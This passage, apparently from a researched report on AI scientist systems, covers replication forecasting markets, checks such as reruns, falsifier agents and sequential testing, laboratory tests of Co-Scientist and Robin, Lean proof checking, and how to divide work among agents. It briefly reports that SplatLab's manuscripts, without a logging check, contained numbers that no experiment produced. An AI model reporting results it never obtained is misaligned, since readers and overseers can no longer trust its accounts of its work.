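SCORE was a harder test. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three automated systems that teams built for the programme, including synthetic markets. The systems' scores had roughly the same spread as human judgments, but they did not separate the claims that replicated from those that failed. The Center for Open Science likewise concluded that none of the three was consistently effective. Andrew Tyner of the Center told The New York Times (2026)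 that AI prediction was "still not that impressive", though he saw some promise in it.

The systems' training data may be part of the reason. Their designers aimed to predict what human experts would say about a claim, and had only a limited set of actual replications to work with. The models that learned to forecast results in AI research, by contrast, had thousands of past outcomes to learn from. Some researchers had doubted machine forecasts of replication before SCORE reported its results. *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* explains that its authors were sceptical of earlier success stories because they had seen errors affect hundreds of machine learning papers in more than a dozen fields.

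### Three rounds of a public challenge

The Center for Open Science then ran a prediction challenge open to anyone with an automated method, including language models. Teams submitted a probability that each claim would replicate, rather than trading. For each claim, they received the text of the finding, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value.

The Center graded these forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

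Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Answering 0.5 every time gives 0.25, which served as the baseline. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it fails, so a team that always answers 0.8 or 0.2 has to be on the correct side 65% of the time just to match the baseline. The score therefore penalises overconfidence heavily, even in a forecaster with some skill.

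| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claims** | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| **Teams** | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| **Teams that beat 0.25** | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| **Claims that replicated** | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| **Difference in replication rate between the fifth of claims that teams rated highest and the fifth they rated lowest** | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

In the first round, every team would have done better by answering 0.5 for all claims. Before the second round, the Center released the outcomes of the first 132 claims as training data. Teams did much better in that round, when about 78% of the claims they rated highest replicated, compared with 33% of those they rated lowest. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a paper on the first two rounds, reports that median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%, and that the top models matched or surpassed earlier attempts to forecast the same claims,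 depending on which claims are compared. The added training data may have helped, but seven of the 15 teams were also new.

The claims in the third round came from a different project, on health behaviour, and only just over half of the teams beat the baseline. The teams' forecasts still separated claims that replicated from those that didn't fairly well, but they were too high. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams may have expected a replication rate like that of the earlier rounds, which was about ten percentage points higher than the actual rate. Many of the claims they were most confident about failed to replicate, and the Brier score penalises confident errors heavily. The scores are also noisy because there were only 41 claims. With that many, a well-calibrated forecaster with a true average Brier score of 0.20 would typically score about 0.03 above or below that.

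These results slightly overstate the teams' accuracy, because each team could submit more than one set of forecasts and the Center for Open Science counted the best. For practical use, the Center wants models that consistently score below 0.20. Human traders have not consistently managed that either. The market on the 28 classic experiments scored 0.22. Holzmeister and colleagues' market scored 0.19, but on a selection of claims that left out most of those with middling prices. The Center planned to publish a fuller analysis in autumn 2026, including what the challenge adds to SCORE's automated forecasts.

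### People and bots in one market

Bots and people might do better together than either would alone, since bots can draw on hundreds of past replications and people can judge whether an experiment makes sense. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with bots like those in the synthetic market, trained on 402 replications. The trading took place in April 2023, so the results are not evidence about current language models.

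The markets covered 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields, and each market ran for 12 hours. Human participants had $25 to invest in each market and kept the proceeds from one randomly chosen market of their five. In three of the fields, the researchers also ran markets without bots.

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that the mixed markets generally matched or beat the bots alone. On average, the mixed markets' prices were slightly closer to the outcomes, but they got fewer individual predictions right. The bots alone priced every claim between 0.61 and 0.76, which amounts to predicting that all 30 would replicate. Seventeen did, so the bots alone made 17 correct predictions, compared with 16 for the mixed markets.

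The bots' prices also hardly distinguished the claims that replicated, which averaged 0.67, from those that failed, which averaged 0.66. Adding people was a slight improvement, lowering the average for failed claims to 0.62 and leaving the other unchanged. In the three fields with human-only markets, closing prices predicted the correct outcome for nine of the 15 claims without bots and for seven with them. These differences are too small to show which kind of market is best, but they suggest that mixing sources of judgment helps little when one source has almost no information about the claim.

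### Markets that choose what to replicate

In most replication markets, the organisers decide in advance which findings to replicate, whereas in a decision market they choose based on the prices. Holzmeister and colleagues ran a decision market on 41 online experiments from the journal *PNAS*. The 162 traders knew from the start that the organisers would replicate the 12 claims with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two of the remaining 17 at random.

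The two random choices keep the betting honest. If only claims at the extremes could pay out, nobody would have a reason to trade on a claim that was likely to finish in the middle, and its price would mean little. With the random draw, a claim in the middle has a 2/17 chance of selection, so the organisers multiplied the payout on the selected ones by 17/2, or 8.5. On average a correct contract is then worth

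2/17 × 8.5 = 1 token

which is the same as for a claim at either extreme. A trader can bet on any claim as if a replication were certain, though with a greater risk of getting nothing.

Ten of the 12 claims with the highest prices replicated (83%), compared with four of the 12 with the lowest (33%). The average prices had implied replication rates of 87% and 30%, so the traders were well calibrated here. But 24 claims are a small sample, and Holzmeister and colleagues describe the evidence as suggestive. The survey they ran beforehand predicted the outcomes almost as well and cost less.

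The choice of criterion mattered in this study too. Another test of replication is whether the new effect is statistically compatible with the original one. Six of the 12 highest-priced claims failed that test, but only three of the lowest-priced did. The test is easy to pass when the original study was small, because a small study is compatible with a wide range of effects. The traders had bet on statistical significance, so the reversal doesn't mean they were wrong. Still, a laboratory that used such prices to decide which findings to build on would need to know which criterion the traders had bet on.

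Selecting both extremes made it easier to test whether prices predicted replication. To find false claims in the literature, organisers could instead replicate those with the lowest prices. To learn as much as possible from each replication, they could choose claims priced near 0.50, where experts are least sure. An AI scientist system that experiments only on its top-ranked hypotheses follows neither rule, and its experiments don't test whether it was right to reject the others.

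### Why a few real tests are enough to discipline forecasters

Traders in a replication market have a reason to think carefully about every claim because they don't know which few will be tested. SCORE planned to replicate about 5% of its claims and eventually completed replications for 164 of the 3,900 papers it sampled, or about 4%. If payouts on tested claims rise to offset the low chance of testing, as in the decision market, a good forecast earns the same on average as if every claim were tested.

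Without tests, a price would be only a guess about what other traders will pay. One way to reward forecasters before the results are in is surrogate scoring, which SCORE's market team used to pay for some survey answers. It treats other people's forecasts as an unreliable version of the truth, estimates how unreliable they are, and corrects for it. This is reasonable when the forecasters have different backgrounds and make different mistakes. But if they are agents running on one model, the method would reward an error they all share, because their agreement would look like confirmation.

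Trading between such agents would also add little if they all had the same documents. The decision market, by contrast, had an average of 65 traders per claim, from psychology, economics and several other fields.

The random tests would be easier to copy than the trading. A tournament's judge could state a probability that each hypothesis will pass a specified experiment. The system would then test a random sample of the hypotheses, including some that the tournament rated poorly, and calculate the judge's Brier score. Designers could keep or replace judges based on this score, much as the synthetic market keeps profitable bots. If a judge gives every hypothesis a probability of either 0.73 or 0.27 and is perfectly calibrated, its average score would be about 0.20, and it would take roughly 60 tests to distinguish it from a judge that always answers 0.5. In machine learning, where many experiments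 take minutes or hours, a system could run that many in a few days. Holzmeister and colleagues took from January 2022 to October 2023 to replicate 26 online surveys and experiments, and 60 laboratory tests of hypotheses about ALS would probably take longer.

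## Experiments, replication and proof checking inside AI systems

Real tests can show how good a tournament's judge is, but some are more trustworthy than others. When an AI scientist system reruns its own code, the output doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but a language model has still chosen the data, the method and the measure of success. Laboratory experiments and proof checkers leave fewer of these choices to the model. Cells or molecules determine the outcome of an experiment, and a proof checker accepts only steps it can verify.

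### How often a test decides what happens next

In an August 2026 survey of 24 systems, Ding and colleagues found nine that close the research loop, meaning that the results of one step determine the next. Seven of the nine act on a mechanical signal, such as a benchmark score or a measure of task success. They also count an automated reviewer's verdict as mechanical, so some of the seven may not rely on an external check. The developers of another system, Claw AI Lab, say it closes the loop, but the material they released doesn't show how.

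Physical experiments guide only one of the nine systems, CAMEO, a materials research system from 2020 that does not use a language model. It measures a sample and uses the result to choose the next experiment. ChatBattery's developers also made a proposed battery material in the laboratory, but the survey does not count this as guidance because the experiment served only to confirm the final candidate and could not redirect the search.

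These counts are approximate. A second person classified ten of the systems from their abstracts and agreed with the first on the level of autonomy for only five. The survey also concentrates on computing research, where physical experiments are rare, so one in nine is not an estimate for AI science as a whole.

### Rerunning the code

A rerun can expose reported numbers that the code never produced, and these can be common. *SplatLab* (Jain and Chandraker, 2026) describes a system for research on Gaussian splatting, a technique that reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from photographs as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs. The system normally links every number in a paper to a logged experiment and stops if it can't. Without this check, all 16 of its manuscripts contained at least one number that matched no log, compared with none when the check was used.

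Outsiders can repeat a run only if the developers release enough material. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 20 have public code, but only nine have public random seeds or execution records. They did not test whether the code still runs.

Rerunning an experiment with new seeds also shows whether a result was luck. One of SplatLab's methods had improved image quality, measured by how closely a reconstructed image matches a real photograph, by 0.18 decibels. Over five seeds, the average improvement was 0.23 decibels, with an uncertainty of 0.09, so the original improvement was not luck.

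A rerun also repeats any mistake in the code, so AutoResearchClaw's eight identical results would presumably have come out the same again.

### Testing on held-out data

Held-out data is data that a system did not use while building a method. Testing on it can reveal that the method has merely memorised its training examples. In Gaussian splatting, researchers usually hold out every eighth photograph and check how well the reconstructed scene predicts the held-out photographs.

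A method can still pass a test for the wrong reason. Some AI systems search for equations that describe physical measurements, and predicting new measurements is a real test of such an equation. But several equations may predict them equally well, and the test can't show which is the true law. Ding and colleagues warn that a strong check on one claim often lends credibility to another that nobody has checked. For example, a telescope observation can confirm that an AI system was right to select an object without confirming the system's claims about the object's spectrum.

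Held-out data also becomes less reliable the more often a system uses it to choose between methods. SplatLab trained 198 variants over 16 runs, or about 12 per run. If 12 variants were exactly as good as the original method, and chance moved each score by about 0.07 decibels, the best of them would typically appear 0.11 decibels better. That is more than half the smallest improvement that Jain and Chandraker report. They classify gains within the noise as marginal, and five of the 16 runs produced marginal gains. Of the other 11, five produced verified improvements, five made other kinds of contribution and one failed.

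### Trying to break a result

SplatLab also includes a falsifier, an agent that tries to make promising methods fail. It works inside a tournament where a language model first judges the ideas. Unlike in Co-Scientist's tournament, the surviving ideas then become working code, and measured image quality decides the matches.

Ratings follow the Elo formula, with K = 32 multiplied by a weight that depends on how thorough the test was. The weight is 0.2 for a quick trial of 100 training steps, 0.5 for full training on one scene and 1 for full training on several. A win over an equally rated rival therefore adds 3.2, 8 or 16 points. When Jain and Chandraker gave every test the same weight, the tournament picked a method that had won the quick trial but came fifth on several scenes.

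The falsifier attacks each surviving method by using unusual scenes or lighting, providing fewer photographs, and changing the training settings. A method loses 30 points for each attack that succeeds, nearly as many as it would lose in two full-weight losses to equal rivals. The falsifier can also veto a method before the system writes a paper about it.

Without the falsifier, 5 of 16 tournament winners failed attacks the researchers had held out for a final test, compared with none of the 16 with it. If the falsifier made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. But the result applies to the kinds of attack the researchers thought of. A method selected for surviving sparse photographs should do well on a new test of that kind, but it may still fail in some other way.

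#### Popper's sequential tests

An agent that keeps testing a false hypothesis will eventually get a favourable result by luck. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced POPPER, a system that addresses this problem. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientific theories must make predictions that observation could refute.

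Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain gene controls how much of an immune signal cells release. One agent proposes something that should be observable if this is true, such as a difference in the signal between cells with high and low activity of the gene. Another agent tests the prediction, usually on existing data, and calculates a p-value. The system then turns the p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that it can multiply across tests. One formula for this is

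e = 1 / (2√p)

If the effect doesn't exist, e averages 1, so the running product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays fair games. The gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten dollars, however long they play. A system that accepts a hypothesis only when the product reaches 10 will therefore accept a false one at most 10% of the time, even if it decides after each test whether to run another.

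| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **2** | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.8 |
| **3** | 0.01 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| **4** | 0.10 | 1.6 | 14.0 |

The disappointing result of the second test lowers the total, so the agent can't ignore it. The hypothesis passes after the fourth test. In a comparison on biological hypotheses, POPPER did about as well as human experts in roughly a tenth of the time.

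The 10% limit holds only if each p-value is valid, and a p-value is not valid if an agent analyses the same data in five ways and reports the best result. A language model also decides whether each prediction follows from the hypothesis. If the immune signal is stronger in cells where the gene is active, both may be responding to a third cause, and further tests on similar data could repeat the same mistake with ever smaller p-values.

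### Reproducing a paper independently

A more demanding check is to have someone who has not seen the original code write new code from the paper's description. If the result depended on a programming error, the new code will probably not reproduce that result.

AI agents have become very good at getting existing code to run. CORE-Bench, a test from 2024, gives agents the code and data of a published paper and asks questions about the output. The best agent at the time completed 21% of the hardest tasks correctly. In December 2025, the benchmark's creators declared it solved after Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95%.

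Replication is harder when agents must write the code from scratch. In PaperBench, agents must reproduce 20 machine learning papers from a leading 2024 conference, and they are graded against checklists made with the papers' authors. The best score in the original 2025 study was 21.0%, though current models are much stronger. Jain and Chandraker cite a test from their own group's earlier work on specialised tools for the task, in which leading models succeeded about 5% of the time on 30 Gaussian splatting papers.

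A failed reproduction is stronger evidence against a paper when the agent is more skilled. For example, if half of a set of papers are sound, and an agent reproduces 30% of the sound ones and 5% of the others, a success raises the chance that a paper is sound from 50% to 86%. A failure lowers it only to 42%, because the agent fails on most sound papers too. If the agent could reproduce 90% of the sound papers and still only 5% of the others, a failure would lower the chance to about 10%. Better agents would therefore make failed reproductions much more worth investigating.

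SplatLab avoids part of the problem by requiring its versions of published methods to match the published results before it builds on them. All 16 winning methods could be reproduced to within one decibel under this requirement, but nine of 16 could not when Jain and Chandraker removed it.

### Whether a model can replicate its own result

Replication requires new data, so rerunning or rewriting the code doesn't count if the data stays the same, whichever model does it. Only 49% of the papers in the SCORE replications held up with new data, and repeating the original calculations could not have tested whether they would.

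A new experiment by the same model is a better candidate for replication. If an agent trains a system on a fresh dataset or measures a new batch of cells, the model doesn't control the result, so the new data could contradict its earlier finding. That possibility is the essential part of a replication. In that sense, a model can replicate its own finding, just as a human laboratory can repeat its own experiment.

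A replication by a second agent running on the same model would not be independent, because the two agents tend to make correlated errors. The second agent may choose the same unsuitable control or misread the new data in the same way. A false result could then pass several replications that all share the same design flaw.

Designers can reduce this risk by giving the job to a different model or a person, and by withholding the original code and result. Research City similarly keeps its "skeptic" agents apart from the agents they check. SplatLab transfers each winning change to a second code library and flags any gain that disappears. This can expose a result that depended on one library's quirks, but not a poor choice of what to measure.

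### Co-Scientist in the laboratory

Google researchers and their collaborators tested Co-Scientist's proposals about leukaemia and liver fibrosis, and gave it a problem in bacterial genetics that biologists had already solved.

| | Who chose what to test | Tested | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leukaemia, approved drugs** | Cancer specialists, from the 30 top-ranked candidates | 5 drugs | 3 |
| **Leukaemia, drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence** | Experts, who took the top three | 3 drugs | 1 |
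| **Liver fibrosis** | Experts, who took three top-ranked hypotheses | 3 targets | 2 |
| **Bacterial gene transfer** | Biologists, who set a question they had already answered | Top-ranked hypothesis, against existing results | Matched |

#### Leukaemia

For the first set of leukaemia drugs, specialists preferred candidates that acted on several processes involved in relapse and resistance to treatment. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin inhibited leukaemia cells, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not. The three successes therefore reflect the specialists' choices as well as Co-Scientist's. Gottweis and colleagues also tested seven drug combinations that the system proposed. In one type of leukaemia cell, the drugs mostly strengthened one another's effects, but in a second type, the drugs in some combinations weakened one another's effects.

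The second set is a harder test because the system had to find drugs that nobody had tried against this leukaemia in the laboratory. Only KIRA6 worked, and the researchers measured how much of it was needed to halve cell growth.

| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| **KG-1a, leukaemia** | 10 |
| **NOMO-1, leukaemia** | 144 |
| **HL-60, leukaemia** | 870 |
| **MOLM-13, leukaemia** | 1,750 |
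| **TK6, not leukaemia** | 180 |

A useful cancer drug should harm cancer cells at lower doses than it harms other cells. KIRA6 was 18 times as potent in KG-1a leukaemia cells as in non-leukaemia TK6 cells, but the TK6 cells were more sensitive to it than the HL-60 and MOLM-13 leukaemia cells were. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether the aim was to treat leukaemia in general or one subtype.

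Success in cell experiments also doesn't show that a drug will work in patients. Binimetinib worked at very low concentrations in three of the four leukaemia cell types, but an earlier trial in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment found little benefit. Gottweis and colleagues suggest trying it earlier in the disease and describe the cell experiments as a first check. They did not report testing any low-ranked drugs for comparison.

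#### Liver fibrosis

The liver study had something closer to a control group. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist which epigenomic changes (changes in how cells package and regulate their DNA) might contribute to fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. The system suggested three proteins or protein families for drugs to block, and one of the paper's authors picked two others after reading the literature.

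The team tested the drugs on miniature livers grown from human stem cells. Blocking two of Co-Scientist's three targets reduced scarring without harming the cells. The drug for the third had no effect on scarring and was toxic. Neither of the scientist's two targets worked. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, is already an approved cancer treatment.

This result favours Co-Scientist, but it compares only three targets with two. If two of the five would have worked regardless of who chose them, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time by chance. People had also narrowed the search to epigenomic changes and built the miniature livers needed to test the ideas.

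#### The gene-transfer dispute

José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London study stretches of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. These stretches can build a protein shell like a virus's but lack the tail that viruses use to inject DNA into a cell. The team had spent years finding out how the same stretches get into different species of bacteria. They found that the stretches attach themselves to the tails of many different viruses, and so can enter whatever bacteria those viruses infect.

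The team then asked Co-Scientist the question. After two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's own finding. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, emphasise that the finding was unpublished. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the team had held it back because of a pending patent, and gave the system only the research question, an introduction and a list of references.

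*New Scientist* pointed out in March 2025 that much of the answer was already in print. Penadés's group had stated in the title of a 2023 paper that these stretches of DNA steal virus tails to spread, and Co-Scientist had access to that paper. At the time, the researchers thought the tails had to come from a virus infecting the same cell. Penadés told the magazine that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and that the system had put them together.

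Both accounts can be true. The final result was not available to copy, but the system had a strong hint and had to extend it from one virus's tail to many. That is a real inference, which the specialists had taken years to reach and confirm, but it is less impressive than proposing tail-stealing from nothing. The people who wrote the question knew the answer, which may have influenced what background they thought relevant. Finally, a single question chosen because it had a known answer can't show how often Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis is right.

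Maria Liakata, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons she was not surprised that an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge. She was more concerned that Google's study gave few technical details and needed so much computing power that other scientists could not easily repeat it without Google.

### Robin and the limits of laboratory tests

Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, gives the AI a larger part in the experimental cycle. It proposes drugs and experiments, analyses the results and uses them to suggest what to do next. FutureHouse applied it to dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. According to Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026), Robin identified a process in retinal cells to target and a drug that nobody had proposed for the disease. It also suggested follow-up studies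 that pointed to possible new targets. People carried out the laboratory work, and the drug still needs preclinical tests and clinical trials.

Robin comes closer than Co-Scientist to the kind of loop that Ding and colleagues found only in CAMEO, because measurements on real cells influence its next proposal. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes both systems' hypotheses as largely straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that". One laboratory experiment can test such a hypothesis fairly clearly. A theory of why ALS begins would need many experiments, and researchers would have to decide how much each one supports it.

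Even a simple experiment needs interpretation. The A-Lab team reported that its automated laboratory had made dozens of new inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned how the products had been identified. If a language model interprets the data, the result still depends partly on the model's judgment, so other people need to be able to examine the raw measurements.

### What a proof checker settles

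In mathematics, software can check the whole argument if the proof is written in a language such as Lean. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the axioms or earlier results. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof is or whether a person or a language model wrote it.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for referees to read, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib. The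 communities certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, ran further computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November.

A panel of reviewer agents could not have established this. Even if each step of a million-step proof had only a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error that every reviewer missed, the proof would have a 63% chance of containing at least one such error. The kernel checks every step by the same fixed rules, so the remaining technical risks are mainly a fault in the checker or an extra assumption hidden in the proof. Separate checkers help catch faults in the kernel, and Lean can help expose hidden assumptions by listing every axiom a proof uses.

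People still have to judge whether the formal statement is the intended one. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, takes only a few lines. In it, every complex number at which the zeta function equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from the known exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathematicians can read those lines and the definitions behind them without reading a proof.

A Lean statement that looks right may mean something else because of small differences in definitions. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A statement may also contain contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved, so a valid proof of it is worthless. Many experts have examined the wording of famous problems, so the risk is greater when a language model invents a conjecture, translates it into Lean and proves it. The kernel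 checks the proof but not whether the translation is faithful. Ding and colleagues therefore give such a system the highest grade for its proof but a much lower one for its translation.

A proof checker also can't be used to judge whether a theorem matters. Lean would certify a correct proof of a pointless fact about large numbers just as it would one of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians know the Riemann hypothesis is important because they have proved many other results by assuming it. A theorem that an AI system poses for itself has no such history, so someone has to decide whether it is worth attention. People may also want to understand why the theorem is true, and a certified proof of 17 million lines doesn't necessarily help with that.

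Proof checkers can't verify most scientific claims. Lean, for example, could verify that a mathematical model of nerve cells predicts the damage seen in ALS, but not that real nerve cells behave like the model.

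## Credit and the division of research effort

A proof checker gives the same verdict whoever wrote the proof, but in human science the author's name matters a great deal. Credit rewards researchers for publishing and makes them answerable for errors, since those praised for a finding also suffer if it turns out to be wrong.

Less obviously, credit affects which approach each researcher takes to a problem. Agents have no desire for recognition, so a designer has to divide the work among them in some other way. Theories of how credit divides work among human researchers show what that substitute has to do.

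### Why everyone choosing the best method can be a mistake

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagined a group of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build toy models and guess. They all agree that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so each of them sensibly uses X-rays. In the story only the models would have worked, and the chemists never find the answer because none of them builds models.

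In a neighbouring country, the chemists care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it has an equal chance of getting the prize, so each chemist's chance falls as more people use the same method. Once the X-ray laboratories are crowded, a selfish chemist does better by switching to models. The chemists in this country therefore try both methods and are more likely than those next door to find the structure.

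Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the theory. Kitcher accepts that du Toit may have been unreasonable to persist but argues that geology was better off because he did.

### Ten agents and two approaches

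Suppose ten agents can work on either of two approaches to a problem. If n agents work on approach A, it succeeds with probability

0.8 × (1 − 0.5^n)

and if n agents work on approach B, it succeeds with probability

0.4 × (1 − 0.5^n)

A's chance of success can never exceed 0.8, however many agents work on it, and B's can never exceed 0.4. Each extra agent closes half of the remaining gap to the limit, so the first few help much more than the last few. Suppose also that a successful approach earns one unit of credit, shared equally among the agents working on it.

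| Agents on A | Agents on B | Expected credit for each agent on A | Expected credit for each agent on B | Chance that at least one approach succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 0 | 0.080 | – | 0.80 |
| **9** | 1 | 0.089 | 0.200 | 0.84 |
| **8** | 2 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.858 |
| **7** | 3 | 0.113 | 0.117 | 0.866 |
| **6** | 4 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.867 |
| **5** | 5 | 0.155 | 0.078 | 0.862 |

If all ten agents start on A, an agent that moves to B raises its expected credit from 0.080 to 0.200. Others follow until seven are on A and three on B. An agent's expected credit would then fall from 0.113 to 0.094 if it left A, or from 0.117 to 0.100 if it left B, so no agent moves. With this split, the chance of at least one success is 0.87, compared with 0.80 when all ten work on A. The best possible split, six on A and four on B, raises the chance by only about 0.001 more.

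The last column assumes that the two approaches succeed or fail independently. If B could work only in cases where A also worked, the seven-three split would succeed 79% of the time and diversifying would gain nothing. This could easily happen if both approaches rest on the same mistaken assumption, which is more likely when agents running on one model propose both. Kitcher assumes the opposite, that at most one method can work, mainly to simplify the algebra. His formula for the selfish split multiplies the total number of researchers by p₁/(p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two ceilings. Here it gives 6.7 agents on A, close to the seven in the table.

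Under the equal-share rule, both groups get credit if both succeed, whereas under the customary priority rule only the first discoverer does. Michael Strevens, who developed Kitcher's approach in 2003, argued that the priority rule suits science because society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing. The rule also draws researchers more strongly towards the most promising approach. In the example, if each approach is equally likely to be first when both succeed, the agents settle at eight on A and two on B, with a 0.858 chance of success. This is slightly worse than under the equal-share rule, but still much better than if everyone chose A.

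Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg objected that Kitcher's and Strevens's models assume that scientists know both how many others are working on each approach and how likely each approach is to succeed. According to Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, slightly weakening two key assumptions changes the models' behaviour so much that they can't support the claim that the priority rule ensures the best division of labour. A program can easily count the agents working on each approach, but estimating an approach's chance of success is as hard for software as it is for people.

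Kitcher also found a case where selfish researchers fail to divide their effort well. Some approaches achieve almost nothing until enough people work on them. Suppose all 100 researchers work on approach A, which has a ceiling of 0.8, while approach B needs 30 people to reach its ceiling of 0.4. In one of Kitcher's formulas for such approaches, progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as researchers join. Under that formula, a researcher who moved to B alone would expect 0.001 units of credit, compared with 0.008 for staying, so nobody moves. If ten moved together, each would expect 0.010. Kitcher concludes that laboratory heads who can take their staff with them make a scientific community more flexible. In an AI scientist system, the program that assigns work can move any number of agents at once.

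### When a program assigns the work

Kitcher introduces the problem by asking how a "philosopher-monarch" with complete control of the scientific workforce would divide it. The designer of an AI scientist system has roughly that control and doesn't need prizes to get agents to work on approach B. But the designer needs to avoid giving all the computing time to the top-rated idea, which would repeat the mistake of the first group of chemists.

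That mistake gets worse when the ratings are unreliable. If the judge wrongly rates B above A and the system puts all ten agents on B, the chance of success falls to 0.40. Wen and colleagues' trained forecasting model was correct about 64% of the time on pairs of unpublished ideas. With a judge that accurate, putting all ten agents on the higher-rated approach would succeed about 66% of the time, while an even split would succeed 86% of the time without any judge. The six-four split would beat the even split only if the judge picked the better approach more than 73% of the time.

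Whether to split at all depends on how quickly extra agents stop helping. In Kitcher's version, n researchers give a method with ceiling p a success chance of

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where k measures how quickly the method responds to effort. With N researchers in total, it is best to divide them if

ln(p₁/p₂) < kN

In the example the left side is 0.69 and the right side is 6.9, so dividing the agents is clearly better. If each agent closed only 5% of the remaining gap instead of half, the right side would be 0.51. Putting all ten agents on A would then succeed 32% of the time, compared with 26% for an even split. The more realistic case depends on the problem, but agents that run on one model and read the same papers probably repeat one another's ideas, so adding more of them to an approach should soon stop helping.

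Co-Scientist and EvoSci counter the concentration of research effort by seeking out unusual ideas, but those ideas still need good ratings to attract further work. Co-Scientist favors matches between similar hypotheses, which may help unusual ideas survive longer because they are compared less often with the leading family of ideas.

A designer could also copy the prize lottery directly by dividing the computing time an approach earns by the number of hypotheses already using it. Programmers of evolutionary algorithms have long used this technique, called fitness sharing. Co-Scientist's similarity graph contains most of the information that fitness sharing would need.

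OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a much larger division of labour. OpenAI assigned groups of agents to every open Millennium Prize problem, each of which carries a $1 million prize, and to a few other problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem is whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where speeds grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.

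About 100 agents then solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and agents could communicate only within their own group. Later, OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the groups' most useful insights and pass them on. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 agents found a proof that flows can break down.

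A well-informed central planner would also spread agents out and then concentrate them once there was evidence. In OpenAI's effort, that evidence was a solved problem rather than a tournament rating. People made the main decisions about where to send the agents. OpenAI didn't run the same effort without dividing the agents into groups, so nobody knows how much the division contributed.

### What credit costs

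In Kitcher's model, the prize works because everyone can recognise whether an answer is correct. Romero (2017) argues in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that the case for the priority rule depends on similar assumptions about whether findings replicate, and that evidence from research on science casts doubt on those assumptions. If published findings may be false, a community needs people to replicate them, and Romero concludes that the priority rule systematically discourages this work.

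The priority rule also encourages haste. Suppose a researcher has a result that is 70% likely to be right. Another month of checking would raise that to 90%, but there is a 40% chance that a rival will publish first. If only correct results earn credit, publishing now earns 0.70 units of credit on average and waiting earns 0.54 (0.6 × 0.9), so the researcher does better to publish now. The philosopher Remco Heesen has modelled this trade-off and argues that credit leads scientists to favour speed over reproducibility in a wide range of situations.

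Failed attempts earn little credit, so many go unreported. Other researchers then waste time repeating them, and the published record makes an idea look more successful than it is.

Agents within a single system could avoid all three problems. They don't have to race one another, and recording a failure takes almost no effort, as EvoScientist's memory of failed ideas shows. The designer can also assign some agents to replicate earlier results, which doesn't put them at a disadvantage if agents get no recognition for new ones.

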